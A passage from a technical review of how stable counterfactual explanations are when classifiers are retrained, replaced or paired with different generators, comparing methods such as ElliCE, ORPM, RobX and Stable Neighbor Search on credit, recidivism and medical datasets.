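| German Credit | 100%, distance 4.00 | 100%, distance 3.99 | 99%, distance 4.23 |
| Australian Credit | 95%, distance 2.51 | 100%, distance 3.29 | 94%, distance 2.82 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 43%, distance 1.79 | 78%, distance 2.31 | 0%, distance 0.60 |

The HELOC row bears on Pawelczyk and colleagues' explanation. T:Rex's counterfactuals were real cases, so they had full data support, yet almost none of them satisfied every test model. ElliCE's were also real cases, but they were nearly twice as far away, and all of them satisfied every test model. Data support alone clearly isn't enough against models chosen to be this difficult. On German Credit, the three methods moved about equally far and did about equally well.

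ElliCE's guarantee covers models inside the ellipsoid, and the COMPAS result shows that real models can fall outside it. Stronger regularisation of H raised the COMPAS figure from 43% to 99.8%, at a distance of 1.99. It also makes the ellipsoid smaller in some directions and changes which tolerance works best. These results are for methods that Turbal and colleagues had already tuned for validity and robustness on validation data.

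The experiments compared ElliCE only with other methods designed to be robust, so they don't show how often ordinary counterfactuals remain valid after a model is replaced, or directly measure how much distance ElliCE adds to them. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, a larger tolerance always means a more distant counterfactual. ElliCE can also suggest impossible changes. For a 44-year-old in German Credit who had asked for 10,127 marks over 48 months, it suggested borrowing 7,584 marks over 37 months and being ten years older. When his age and other fixed features were held constant, it suggested asking for 7,073 marks over about 35 months and registering a telephone.

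### Advice that suits a list of models

Jabbari's method, ORPM, starts from a list of particular models instead of an ellipsoid, so it can mix linear models with neural networks. It gives every model equal weight and looks for the change, within a fixed budget, that works best across the weighted models. It then raises the weight of the models on which that change works worst and searches again. After many rounds, it averages the changes it found if the problem is convex, as it is for linear models with a suitable loss. For decision trees, it keeps the change whose worst result on any model is best.

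The theory guarantees little after a realistic number of rounds. With 24 models and a loss between 0 and 1, getting within 0.005 of the best possible result could take about 508,000 rounds, even if each search were perfect. In practice, 200 rounds were usually enough. In 132 of 135 set-ups on datasets other than Give Me Some Credit, continuing to 1,000 rounds did not change the share of people who got advice that satisfied every model.

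In an experiment with five decision trees on COMPAS, ordinary counterfactuals were less likely than ORPM's to get the desired prediction from all five trees. Jabbari generated the nearest counterfactual for one tree and tested it on all five. With changes limited to 2 standardised units, this worked for 43.0% of people, compared with 62.5% for ORPM. With a limit of 10, the figures were 49.5% and 78.5%. A higher limit helps the ordinary method only by letting it find counterfactuals for more people on the one tree, whereas ORPM can also use it to find changes that work on the others. Jabbari reports the limit but not the distance people actually moved, so the added distance is unknown.

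Trees also conflicted with each other much more than linear models did. On German Credit with 12 trees and a budget of 2, 94.5% of people could satisfy every tree if they were allowed a different change for each, but only 53.4% could do it with a single change. Conflicts between linear models had reduced the share by only 7.2 percentage points at the same budget. Allowing modestly larger changes resolved most of the conflicts between trees, as a single change worked for 90.9% of people with a budget of 3 and for everyone tested with a budget of 5.

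On the Give Me Some Credit dataset with a budget of 1, applicants under 40 were 6.7 percentage points less likely than older ones to be able to satisfy a single tree, on average. The gap grew to 29.5 points when one change had to satisfy 12 trees.

Even if the list of models is longer, the bank may adopt one that isn't on it. Jabbari compared ORPM with ElliCE on the 24 linear models that ORPM had used, then on 50 others drawn from ElliCE's ellipsoid. A counterfactual again counted as a success only if every model accepted it.

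| Dataset and budget | ORPM, 24 known models | ORPM, 50 others | ElliCE, 24 known models | ElliCE, 50 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, 2 | 57.0% | 35.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| German Credit, 5 | 100% | 99.0% | 25.5% | 27.0% |
| COMPAS, 5 | 94.0% | 72.5% | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit, 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.0% |

ORPM did at least as well as ElliCE on the new models for four of the six datasets, even though the new models came from the set that ElliCE is meant to cover. However, on Give Me Some Credit (last row), ORPM's advice satisfied all 24 known models every time but never satisfied all 50 others at once. The budget for that dataset is also unrealistic, since it allows a change of 50 standard deviations.

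### Choosing the models and the advice together

A bank could also keep several models and decide by majority vote. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) examines which counterfactuals such a bank should give a refused applicant. If the bank passes on the counterfactuals from every model that voted to refuse, some may fail on other models in the majority, but if it keeps only those that work on all of them, there may be none left.

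Their method decides on the models and the counterfactuals together:

1. Each model makes a decision about the applicant, and the NICE generator produces one counterfactual for each model.
2. The method draws a graph of conflicts. Two models conflict if their decisions differ, and a model conflicts with a counterfactual if it would not accept it. Each model is linked to its own counterfactual. If the bank prefers some models, for example because they are simpler, a less preferred model can't challenge a more preferred one.
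3. It looks for groups of models and counterfactuals that have no conflicts inside them and can answer every challenge from outside.
4. It returns the largest such group, with its decision and its counterfactuals.

This can reverse the majority's decision. In one of the paper's examples, three models reject an applicant and two approve. No counterfactual is valid for all three rejecting models, while each approving model's counterfactual is valid for the other. When accuracy is ranked first and simplicity second, the method follows the two approving models and approves the applicant. A bank might reasonably hesitate to grant a loan on the grounds that the rejecting models had no shared counterfactual.

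Jiang, Rago and colleagues tested the method on HELOC, COMPAS and German Credit. For each dataset they trained 150 neural networks in five sizes, varying the random seeds and training cases. The average accuracy of the five sizes differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. They then drew groups of 10, 20 or 30 networks and pooled the counterfactuals from the networks that gave the majority prediction. At least one counterfactual in the pool nearly always failed on some network in that majority. For up to 70% of the people tested, no counterfactual in the pool worked for every network in the majority.

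The first of these results sounds worse than it is, because a single failure is enough for a person to be counted. If eight models refuse someone, testing each model's counterfactual on the other seven gives 56 tests. Even if each test independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all 56 succeed is only about 6%. The figure of up to 70% is more informative, since it means that nothing in the pool would have worked for all the models that refused the person.

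Argumentative ensembling always returned at least one counterfactual, and each one was valid for all the models the method had kept. Jiang and colleagues don't report distances, but the method only selects from the NICE counterfactuals and doesn't move them farther from the applicant's original data. However, it leaves some models out, and if the bank later relies on one of those, the applicant has no assurance that the advice will work.

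With 30 models and no preferences, the version that always keeps each model together with its counterfactual was slightly less accurate than majority voting on HELOC (71.0% against 71.6%) and COMPAS (85.8% against 85.9%). The loss was larger on German Credit (68.2% against 70.9%). Preferring accurate models raised accuracy to at least that of majority voting on all three datasets, but Jiang and colleagues ranked the models by their accuracy on the same people they used for the test. A bank would have to rank them on past applicants, and the gain might be smaller.

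## Retraining the same model with a new seed or one record fewer

Retraining on the same data and settings with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, gives a slightly different model. Its accuracy is usually almost the same. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) lists accuracies for five seeds on each of five datasets. Accuracy ranges from 95.6% to 96.5% on breast cancer data and from 93.6% to 94.3% on spam. On a credit dataset, however, one seed reached 87.5% while the other four reached about 79%.

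### Five models of the same hospital data

In the Leiden University bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Counterfactual Robustness Across Independently Trained Predictive Models*, Emekçi (2026) trained five XGBoost models on records from 130 US hospitals, changing only the seed. The models predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

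The thesis gives an accuracy of 66.9% for one XGBoost model and describes the five models as comparable, without listing their accuracies. Emekçi also tried a random forest, which was 88.8% accurate. But the published figures imply that only about 11% of patients returned within 30 days, so a model that never predicted a return would be about as accurate as the forest. The forest identified 5% of the returning patients, compared with 59% for XGBoost.

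Emekçi used DiCE to produce three counterfactuals for each of 50 patients under each of five models, 750 in all. All five models had correctly predicted that these patients would return. The counterfactuals could change only the length of stay and the numbers of laboratory tests, procedures and medications. Emekçi screened 121 patients to find 50 for whom every model yielded three counterfactuals, so the results exclude the patients for whom counterfactuals were hardest to find.

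| Measure | How it works | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model validity | Share of the five models that accept a counterfactual, including the model it was made for | 0.648 | 0.606–0.687 |
| Feature-set consistency | Number of features that both of two counterfactuals change, divided by the number that at least one changes | 0.513 | 0.485–0.544 |
| Direction consistency | Share of the changes to a feature that go in the more common direction | 0.806 | 0.785–0.827 |
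| Magnitude consistency | 1 minus the gap between two changes in the same direction, as a share of the feature's allowed range | 0.845 | 0.829–0.860 |

Suppose one counterfactual shortens a patient's stay and cuts her medications, while another only cuts her medications. They share one of the two changed features, so their feature-set consistency is 0.5. If the first cuts medications by 30% of the allowed range and the second by 10%, their magnitude consistency is 0.8.

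Every counterfactual works on the model it was generated for, so its validity across the five models is at least 20%. Excluding that model lowers the average validity from 65% to 56%, so the other four rejected 44% of counterfactuals on average. All five models accepted 26.5% of the counterfactuals, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the other four had each accepted independently with a probability of 56%. Some counterfactuals therefore probably lie well past every model's boundary, while others have barely crossed one.

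Emekçi concludes that the models disagree mainly about which features to change, and largely agree on direction and size when they pick the same feature. The scores don't support that comparison, because chance alone produces higher values for direction and size than for feature choice. If five changes each went up or down at random, on average 69% would go in the more common direction. Two increases of random size would have an average magnitude consistency of 0.83 for a patient in the middle of a feature's range and 0.67 for one at the bottom. Two counterfactuals that each changed two of the four features at random would average only 0.39 for feature-set consistency.

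### Disagreement that comes from DiCE

Emekçi attributes the differences between counterfactuals to the models because DiCE ran with the same settings each time. But DiCE can return different counterfactuals when it is run again on the same model, and the thesis does not report its search mode or a seed. Emekçi also did not run DiCE twice on the same model to measure this variation.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, ran DiCE's random search on random forests for the Adult Income data, with 50 seeds for the forest and 50 for DiCE. By their description, the search for a single counterfactual replaces one randomly chosen feature with a value from another person in the training data, then tries two features, then three, and stops at the first combination that changes the decision. The number of features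 changed, averaged over 500 people, varied less with the forest's seed than with DiCE's.

Asking for three varied counterfactuals also lowers feature-set consistency. Suppose two identical models each give a patient the same three counterfactuals, one changing only the length of stay, one only the laboratory tests and one only the medications. Emekçi compares every counterfactual from the first model with every one from the second. Three of the nine pairs match and six share no changed features, so the average is 0.33 even though the two sets of counterfactuals are identical.

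Cross-model validity does not have this problem, because two identical models would accept each other's counterfactuals whatever DiCE did at random. The 44% rejection rate must therefore come from differences between the models, although its size also depends on how far past the boundary DiCE places the counterfactuals. The interval reflects only the choice of people, as with Christodoulou and Sun's significance tests, because Emekçi resampled the 50 patients but kept the same five models.

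### Earlier results on neural networks

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) had found larger failures several years earlier in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*. They trained one neural network on each of six datasets and generated counterfactuals for each network. They then trained 100 more networks with new seeds and another 100 with one training record removed and the same starting weights. On brain recordings used to detect seizures, the invalidation rate reached 94% for both kinds of retraining.

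That rate is far above the 50% a coin toss would give. The generator, projected gradient descent, came from research on fooling neural networks with small changes to their inputs. The seizure data have 178 features, so the generator could probably find many points that only the original network would misclassify.

Removing one of about 7,800 training records from the HELOC credit data invalidated 55% of the counterfactuals from another generator. Removing a record probably also changes which cases the network processes together during training, so it may act partly like a new seed. New seeds usually invalidated more counterfactuals. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) reports a similar gap for ROAR, a generator designed to withstand model changes. On one dataset, ROAR's cross-model validity was 44% between networks with different seeds and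 88% between networks that each left out a different 1% of the training records.

Black and colleagues do not report the accuracy of their networks. Kostrzewa and Zięba report balanced accuracies, averaged over the two classes, of 96.7% to 98.8% for their five networks for diagnosing breast cancer. Despite this high accuracy, only 50% of the counterfactuals made with Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid when the seed changed.

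A method that guaranteed robustness to small changes in a network's parameters did even worse on the same data. Under such changes, 94% of its counterfactuals stayed valid, but only 11% did under a new seed. Kostrzewa and Zięba then estimated the size of the parameter changes from independently trained networks and got a value more than 80 times the one they had used. In a small test with this larger value, the method found no counterfactuals.

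### Why going further may not help

For a linear classifier, moving a counterfactual further from the applicant and straight away from the boundary makes it more likely to stay valid after retraining. A neural network can have several boundaries, so moving away from one may bring the counterfactual close to another.

Suppose a network approves applicants only if their income is between $45,000 and $52,000, and an applicant earns $40,000. A counterfactual income of $46,000 is $1,000 from the nearest boundary. An income of $51,500 is almost twice as far from the applicant's but only $500 from a boundary. If retraining narrows the approved range by $700 at each end, the network still approves an income of $46,000 but rejects $51,500.

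Black and colleagues prove that such points exist even in a network with one hidden layer. Given two boundaries at right angles, they construct a point that lies on the second boundary but is at least as far from the first as the original point was. The proof does not establish how often a generator will choose such a point.

They also measured how well distance from the original input predicted the invalidation rate. Distance explained at most 17% of the variation on any dataset, and 6% or less on five of the six. But this test mixes people who start close to the boundary with people who start far away. Under Model A, the applicant earning $40,000 has a counterfactual at a distance of 0.5, while an applicant earning $30,000 with the same savings has one at 1.5. Both counterfactuals score 53, so Model C rejects both. Distance from the applicant would therefore be a poor predictor even for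 linear models. Invalidation depends instead on how far the counterfactual lies past the boundary. Hamman and colleagues increased that distance when they raised validity on HELOC.

### Confidence and local steepness

Black and colleagues suggest looking at the network around the counterfactual instead. Its confidence is the score it gives the desired decision, between 0 and 1. The local Lipschitz constant limits how fast an output can change nearby. A function h has a Lipschitz constant K in a region if

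‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ≤ K ‖x′ − x‖

for any two points x and x′ there. Suppose a counterfactual scores 0.9, the threshold is 0.5, and K for the score is 0.1. The score would have to fall by 0.4, and it can fall by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, so there is no boundary within 4 units in any direction, provided K holds that far out. Distance from the applicant says nothing about the boundaries on the other side. The retrained network could still differ from the old one, but a small change in its scores is less likely to reverse a decision where confidence is high and the score changes slowly.

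Their theorem covers a simpler case, in which only the last layer changes. It limits how much the network's average slope can change along a chosen set of points, which they use as a sign of how far nearby boundaries may move:

change in slope ≤ K [s(1 − s) ‖w − λw′‖ + C]

Here s is the score, w and w′ are the old and new weights in the last layer, and K is the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. λ adjusts for the difference between the old and new scores, and C depends on the size of the weights and how much they may change. A smaller K lowers the whole bound, while higher confidence lowers only the first term, because s(1 − s) falls from 0.25 at s = 0.5 to 0.09 at s = 0.9.

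The bound is loose. If the last layer does not change, neither does the slope, but the bound is still at least K‖w‖/2. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly limit how many counterfactuals fail. The theorem gives a reason to try a search based on confidence and steepness, but the experiments have to show whether that search works.

### Stable Neighbor Search

Their method, Stable Neighbor Search, starts with a counterfactual from any generator and looks for a better one nearby. The original plan was to maximise the score minus the steepest slope, but that takes too much computation. The method instead maximises

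∫₀¹ s(t x′) dt

within a fixed radius of the starting counterfactual. This is the average score along the straight line from the zero point to the new counterfactual x′, which the program estimates from 10 points. A high average requires the score to rise early on the line and then stay high, so it favours confident points with no sudden rise just before them.

The zero point depends on how the data are scaled. In German Credit, where Black and colleagues centred each feature on its mean, zero is the average applicant. In HELOC, where the features run from 0 to 1, zero is an imaginary applicant with the lowest value for every feature. Rescaling the data could therefore change the advice.

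The table shows results for projected gradient descent, before and after the extra search. In each cell, the first percentage is the invalidation rate with one record removed, and the second is the rate with a new seed.

| Dataset | Before | Distance | After | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28%, 61% | 1.02 | 0%, 12% | 3.03 |
| Seizures | 94%, 94% | 1.36 | 4%, 16% | 3.60 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 4%, 9% | 0.08 | 0%, 0% | 0.22 |
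| Warfarin doses | 10%, 12% | 0.31 | 1%, 2% | 0.50 |
| HELOC | 4%, 11% | 0.32 | 0%, 0% | 1.79 |
| Taiwanese credit | 4%, 24% | 0.75 | 0%, 11% | 2.78 |

The improvement is large, but the counterfactuals ended up 1.6 to 5.6 times as far from the original inputs. Some of the gain may come from placing them further past the boundary, though distance can't explain all the results. On the Taiwanese data, a generator that minimised straight-line distance by another method produced counterfactuals at an average distance of 2.65, and new seeds invalidated 72% of them. Stable Neighbor Search produced counterfactuals at a similar average distance, 2.78, and new seeds invalidated only 11%.

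Black and colleagues did not compare the method with a search for high confidence alone at the same distance. They measured how well distance predicts invalidation, but not how well confidence or the Lipschitz constant does. The evidence that confidence and the Lipschitz constant are better guides than distance is therefore that a search using both succeeds.

They also compared it with Pawelczyk and colleagues' data-supported generator, which usually produced more distant counterfactuals with higher invalidation rates. That generator found counterfactuals for only 38% of people in German Credit and 14% in the Taiwanese data, so the two methods' averages cover different people.

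### Removing one record from German Credit

Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on XGBoost in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*. They trained a model on 700 German Credit applicants, then retrained it 20 times with one applicant removed. The model's accuracy was 73%, slightly above the 70% baseline for this dataset.

Two of their generators look for the closest counterfactual. Feature Tweaking changes features so that individual trees give a different answer, and FOCUS replaces the trees' sharp splits with smooth curves that a search can follow. 72.9% of Feature Tweaking's counterfactuals and 72.8% of FOCUS's remained valid. The other two return real cases. One picks the nearest accepted case, and FACE picks one that the applicant could reach through a chain of similar people. The paper's main table gives 92.5% for the nearest case and 84.4% for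 FACE, but the appendix swaps these figures. The appendix is probably right, because FACE did better in the related tests there, with 95.0% against 79.1% when the generators used straight-line distance.

To find counterfactuals that would last longer, they defined a stability score:

R(x) = mean of M(x′) − standard deviation of M(x′)

where M is the model's score and the points x′ are 1,000 random points around x. In a model made of trees, a point with a high score can sit beside much lower ones. Suppose a counterfactual scores 0.9, but half the points around it score 0.9 and half score 0.3. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.3, so R is only 0.3. A counterfactual surrounded by points that all score 0.7 has an R of 0.7.

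Their method, RobX, tests whether a counterfactual's R reaches a chosen threshold τ. If it does not, RobX moves it step by step towards a nearby real case that passes. A theorem limits the chance that a retrained model will reject a real case that passes:

P(rejection) ≤ V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²)

V is the largest standard deviation of the retrained models' scores at real cases. The theorem also assumes that the retrained models' average score at the counterfactual is above R. Dutta and colleagues used a threshold of 0.65 on HELOC, which gives a limit of 31% when V = 0.1. They used 0.93 on German Credit, which gives a limit of 5% for the same V.

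RobX raised the validity of FOCUS's counterfactuals after retraining without one German Credit record from 72.8% to 100%, but it also raised their average distance from 0.12 to 2.71. In another experiment, Dutta and colleagues retrained on the other half of the training data. Their table shows that RobX raised the distance for Feature Tweaking on German Credit from 0.13 to 2.17, although they describe the added distance in that experiment as slight.

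That experiment also tested the simpler remedy of requiring a score well above 0.5. On HELOC, FOCUS's counterfactuals had a validity of 33% at an average distance of 0.17. Requiring a score of 0.7 raised validity to 98.8% and distance to 0.34, while RobX reached 99.9% validity at a distance of 0.55. Dutta and colleagues prefer RobX because the simpler method gave less realistic counterfactuals and took longer. An applicant might still prefer the simpler method, because its counterfactuals require much smaller changes and are valid almost as often.

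RobX has also performed well on other models. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests on neural networks, its validity never fell below 99.4% on any dataset or for any kind of model change. On HELOC, its less demanding version had an average distance of 0.96, compared with 0.44 for Wachter and colleagues' method. The nearest accepted real case was almost as far away, at 0.86, but had an average validity of 83%, so distance alone does not explain RobX's result.

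### Why more trees don't solve the problem

Each tree in a random forest uses a random sample of the data and considers random sets of features, so two forests trained on the same data can differ. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, trained pairs of forests on identical data and tested whether counterfactuals made for the first forest were also valid for the second. They used integer programming to find the exact closest counterfactual, so the generator added no randomness. The table shows cross-model validity for forests of two sizes.

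| Dataset | Features | 100 trees | 400 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 11 | 62% | 59% |
| COMPAS | 5 | 92% | 92% |
| Credit card default | 14 | 27% | 39% |
| German Credit | 9 | 35% | 47% |
| Online news | 47 | 32% | 49% |
| Phishing | 30 | 80% | 89% |
| Spam | 57 | 17% | 24% |
| Student performance | 30 | 39% | 53% |

Forel and colleagues explain why adding trees to a forest does not by itself make its closest counterfactuals robust to retraining. Let p be the probability that a newly trained tree votes for the desired decision at a given point. The trees are independent given the training data, so the number of votes for that decision in a forest of N trees follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and p. A closest counterfactual gets just over half the votes, which suggests that p is about 0.5 there. A second forest trained on the same data is then about as likely to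 give the undesired decision as the desired one, whether it has 100 trees or 400.

Many of the results are well below 50%, probably because of the same selection effect as in Hamman and colleagues' retraining results. The generator tends to find points where this particular forest happens to have more votes than expected from p. With 400 trees, the share of votes is a more precise estimate of p, so there is less chance variation to exploit. That fits the table, where validity rose towards 50% on all five datasets that had been below it.

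COMPAS and Phishing have only binary or whole-number features. A change to such a feature often cannot stop exactly at the decision boundary, so the counterfactual may go well past it. Forel and colleagues found that counterfactuals survived retraining most often when a few features mattered a lot, especially discrete ones. Counterfactuals were hardest to keep valid on the spam data, which have 57 continuous features.

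Their remedy is to require more than a bare majority of the votes. They choose a risk of failure α and find the value of p at which a new forest has probability α of not giving the desired decision a majority. The first forest's share of votes must reach that value. For a risk of 10%, this means about 57 of 100 trees, or 214 of 400. The larger forest needs a smaller share because chance has less effect on its vote. A more cautious version adds a margin because the first forest's votes only estimate p.

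The basic version met its target on every dataset except spam, which needed the cautious version. Forel and colleagues describe the added distance as small. In these forests, requiring counterfactuals to resemble real cases gave lower validity and greater distance than requiring a clear majority of the trees' votes. When the second forest also received 25% more data, the basic version missed its target on the two smallest datasets as well.

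The vote threshold requires independent trees, so it does not apply to XGBoost, where each tree depends on the ones before it. A more general approach, which Jabbari's method uses and Emekçi suggests for future work, is to look for advice that works for several models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires a chosen share of retrained models to agree. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) presents a related method, BetaRCE, which uses sampled models to estimate how likely a counterfactual is to remain valid when the model changes. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's tests, its validity stayed above 91% for every kind of model change, including new seeds.

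### Accuracy within and between datasets

Models retrained with a new seed often reject the original model's counterfactuals even though their accuracy is almost the same, so accuracy does not determine which counterfactuals work. But because accuracy varies so little between seeds, these experiments cannot show whether a more accurate model would give more stable explanations.

Comparing datasets is also inconclusive. Across all eight kinds of model change, counterfactuals made with Wachter and colleagues' method averaged 68% validity on Kostrzewa and Zięba's breast cancer data. On their other three datasets, where balanced accuracy was only 72% to 74%, they averaged between 52% and 60%. Accuracy could explain the difference, but the breast cancer data also have more features and fewer cases than the other datasets.

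A better test would train forests of several depths on the same data, so that some were more accurate than others, and retrain each type many times. If Forel and colleagues are right, a counterfactual with barely half the votes would be unreliable at any level of accuracy. Accuracy might still affect how much more an applicant has to change to win 57 votes out of 100 instead of 51. If the share of votes rises more steeply in a more accurate forest, that additional change would be smaller.

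## Changing the explanation method while the classifier stays the same

A bank can change the advice it gives by installing a different counterfactual generator, even if it keeps the same classifier. In Christodoulou and Sun's noise experiment, the choice of generator affected drift on German Credit far more than the choice of classifier did, and DiCE's random search gave different advice even when the model had barely changed. If the generator is the main cause of unstable explanations, comparing classifiers by accuracy will miss that cause.

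### Ten generators on the same classifiers

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 tabular datasets. They then ran ten counterfactual generators, four of them versions of NICE, on 200 test cases per dataset.

In one case from the Adult Income dataset, the classifier predicted that a 26-year-old widow in a repair job earned less than $50,000. Two versions of NICE changed only her capital gain, from $0 to $8,614. DiCE's counterfactual had a capital gain of $28,533 and an age of 50. GeCo, a genetic search, returned a married 17-year-old of another race, born in Hong Kong. SEDC, which adds one change at a time, returned a 39-year-old man with a master's degree, listed as both never married and a wife. CBR, another generator, found no counterfactual.

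To measure how far generator A disagrees with generator B, the paper uses

disagreement of A with B = |E_A \ E_B| / |E_A|

where E_A is the set of features that A changes, and the numerator counts those that B leaves alone. For the widow, DiCE changes two features and NICE only one of them, so DiCE's disagreement with NICE is 50% and NICE's with DiCE is zero. The measure ignores the size of each change, so advice to earn $45,000 and advice to earn $90,000 would agree perfectly. It also counts length as disagreement. If one generator changes eight features and another changes two of the same eight, the first disagrees with the second by 75%.

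With the random forests, the average disagreement was 4.6% between two generators that both return a nearby real case, 59% between DiCE and the version of NICE that changes the fewest features, and 87% between GeCo and CBR. Replacing the forests with neural networks changed no pair's figure by more than about 10 percentage points. Brughmans, Melis and Martens conclude that the classifier has little or no influence on disagreement.

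They also worried about manipulation, since a lender whose model relies on race could pick a generator that leaves race out of the explanation. On average, at least one counterfactual left out any given feature 99.6% of the time. The sparsest version of NICE alone leaves out about 85% of features, which makes that figure less surprising. Together, the ten generators changed 62% of features with the forests and 63% with the networks. GeCo alone reportedly changed 74%, which is impossible if both averages cover the same cases. GeCo probably failed on some of them.

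Accuracy made little difference to the overall share of features that the generators changed. On one artificial dataset, the network had an AUC of 1.000 and the forest 0.674, yet the generators changed 42% of features with the network and 38% with the forest. On another, the AUCs were 1.000 and 0.896, and the generators changed 60% of features with both models.

These results measure how much generators disagree about one classifier, not how much the advice changes when the classifier does. Suppose every generator recommends more income under rule f from the three-rule example and more savings under rule g. The generators agree under both rules, so the classifier has no effect on disagreement as the paper measures it, but replacing f with g changes the advice completely. Comparing each generator's counterfactuals for the same person under the forest and the network would have shown how often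 this happens.

Some of the disagreement comes from generators having different aims. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, notes that the usual criteria can conflict, that even very similar methods can return clearly different counterfactuals, and that no method is best overall. Stefanowski describes one remedy, which is to run several generators and discard any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If several remain, the method picks the one closest to a hypothetical counterfactual with the best value on every criterion.

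The result still depends on the criteria. Under Model A, the refused applicant has received three suggestions: an income of $45,000, an income of $46,000 with savings of $6,000, or an income of $52,000. If the criteria are distance and the number of features changed, only the first remains. If the bank adds the model's score as a third criterion, all three remain, because the more distant counterfactuals score higher.

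### Three kinds of classifier with similar accuracy

In *Benchmarking Counterfactual Algorithms for XAI*, Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2022) trained a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network to similar accuracy on each of five datasets. They ran up to four counterfactual generators on 20 test cases per dataset, five times each, and concluded that the kind of model had no significant effect on the counterfactuals.

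That conclusion rests mainly on the distance between the counterfactuals and the original cases, which does not measure stability. For example, rules f and g both put the applicant's counterfactual at a distance of 1, but in different directions. The distances also only partly support the conclusion. The table shows the average sum of the changes for the tree, the forest and the network, in that order. Growing Spheres samples points further and further from the original case until one changes the decision, and Prototype steers the search towards a typical case of the other class.

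| Generator | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 0.13, 0.73, 1.04 | 0.04, 0.19, 0.31 |
| DiCE | 0.94, 3.13, 1.35 | 0.63, 0.79, 0.73 |
| Prototype | 9.83, 9.83, 9.83 | 2.51, 2.49, 2.60 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 24.84, 24.84, 24.84 | 5.17, 5.09, 5.79 |

With Growing Spheres, the network's counterfactuals were about eight times as far away as the tree's on both datasets. With the last two generators, the classifier hardly mattered, but these searches do not seem to have worked properly. Three different classifiers are unlikely to produce the same average distance to two decimal places if the search follows their boundaries. Wachter and colleagues' method is supposed to minimise distance, yet on the breast cancer tree its counterfactuals were about 190 times as far away as those from Growing Spheres. A tree's score is flat between splits, so it gives no direction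 to a search that follows the slope.

Moreira and colleagues explain their result by saying that counterfactuals are always faithful to the model. But a faithful explanation should change when the model does. They also write that decision trees give the best counterfactuals, which is hard to reconcile with the model having no impact. A safer reading of their table is that the classifier's effect depends on the generator.

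### Similar people and dissimilar advice

Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, directly measured stability as input sensitivity. They added random noise to a case, generated a new counterfactual and recorded its distance from the original one. They tested softmax regression (logistic regression extended to several classes), a decision tree, and GLVQ, which compares each case with a few typical examples of each class. For each classifier, they generated both closest and data-supported counterfactuals. The table gives the median distance, with results for the closest counterfactuals first.

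| Dataset | Softmax regression | Decision tree | GLVQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 10.16, 1.87 | 9.25, 2.42 | 9.95, 1.74 |
| Breast cancer | 24.04, 22.48 | 24.05, 23.11 | 23.34, 21.42 |
| Handwritten digits | 53.71, 48.78 | 56.56, 49.40 | 57.66, 49.46 |

The data-supported counterfactuals moved less in all nine comparisons. The reduction was 74% to 83% on the wine data, but only 9% to 14% on the digits and 4% to 8% on breast cancer.

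The closest counterfactuals moved mostly because they kept most of the noise added to the original case. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 in each feature, so it changed each feature by about 0.8 on average. That adds up to 10.4 over the 13 wine features, 23.9 over the 30 breast cancer features, and 51 over the 64 pixels of a digit. The closest counterfactuals moved by nearly the same amounts.

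The large improvement on the wine data might have arisen because the generator returns roughly the same typical wine for every case. Laugel and colleagues warned that explainers like this can score well. Measuring how far the counterfactuals are from the original cases would help show how much of the gain came from this.

For linear classifiers, Artelt and colleagues prove an exact result. Let w be the direction at right angles to the boundary, with length 1. If noise δ moves a person, the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance moves by

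δ − (w·δ)w

The counterfactual moves by exactly the part of the noise that runs parallel to the boundary. With d features and a standard deviation of 1, its expected squared movement is therefore d − 1. Instability rises with the number of features, which Artelt and colleagues call a "curse of dimensionality". They found the same rise for decision trees and GLVQ on artificial data.

Part of the curse of dimensionality comes from how the noise is added, because the person's expected squared movement also grows with the number of features, d. With two features, the expected squared movement is 1 for the counterfactual and 2 for the person. With 100 features, these values are 99 and 100. In this setting the counterfactual never moves further than the person does, so the ratio of its movement to the person's, like the ratio Laugel and colleagues discuss, would never exceed 1.

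The formula d − 1 does not contain the classifier's weights, so all linear classifiers with the same number of features are equally sensitive to this noise, even if one is 99% accurate and another is no better than chance. This result requires distance to be measured in a straight line.

### Generators that use generative models

In *Robustness Analysis of Counterfactual Explanations from Generative Models*, Sahatova, De Smedt and Lu (2025) tested three newer counterfactual generators on handwritten digits. Each uses a generative model, a network that learns to produce realistic images. REVISE runs a new search through the model's compressed codes for each image. C3LT trains another network to convert the code of one digit into the code of another, and CounteRGAN learns what to add directly to the image.

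The classifiers had the same network design. One distinguished 1s from 8s with 99.95% accuracy, and the other distinguished more digits with 98.16% accuracy. Sahatova and colleagues retrained each with ten new seeds and tested whether the retrained classifiers still labeled the original counterfactuals as 8s.

The reported invalidation rates count every attempt, including counterfactuals that never worked on the original classifier. On the two-digit task, CounteRGAN's rate is 1.5% and REVISE's is 19.5%, but only 15% of CounteRGAN's counterfactuals worked on the original classifier. The table instead gives approximate cross-model validity among the counterfactuals that worked on the original classifier.

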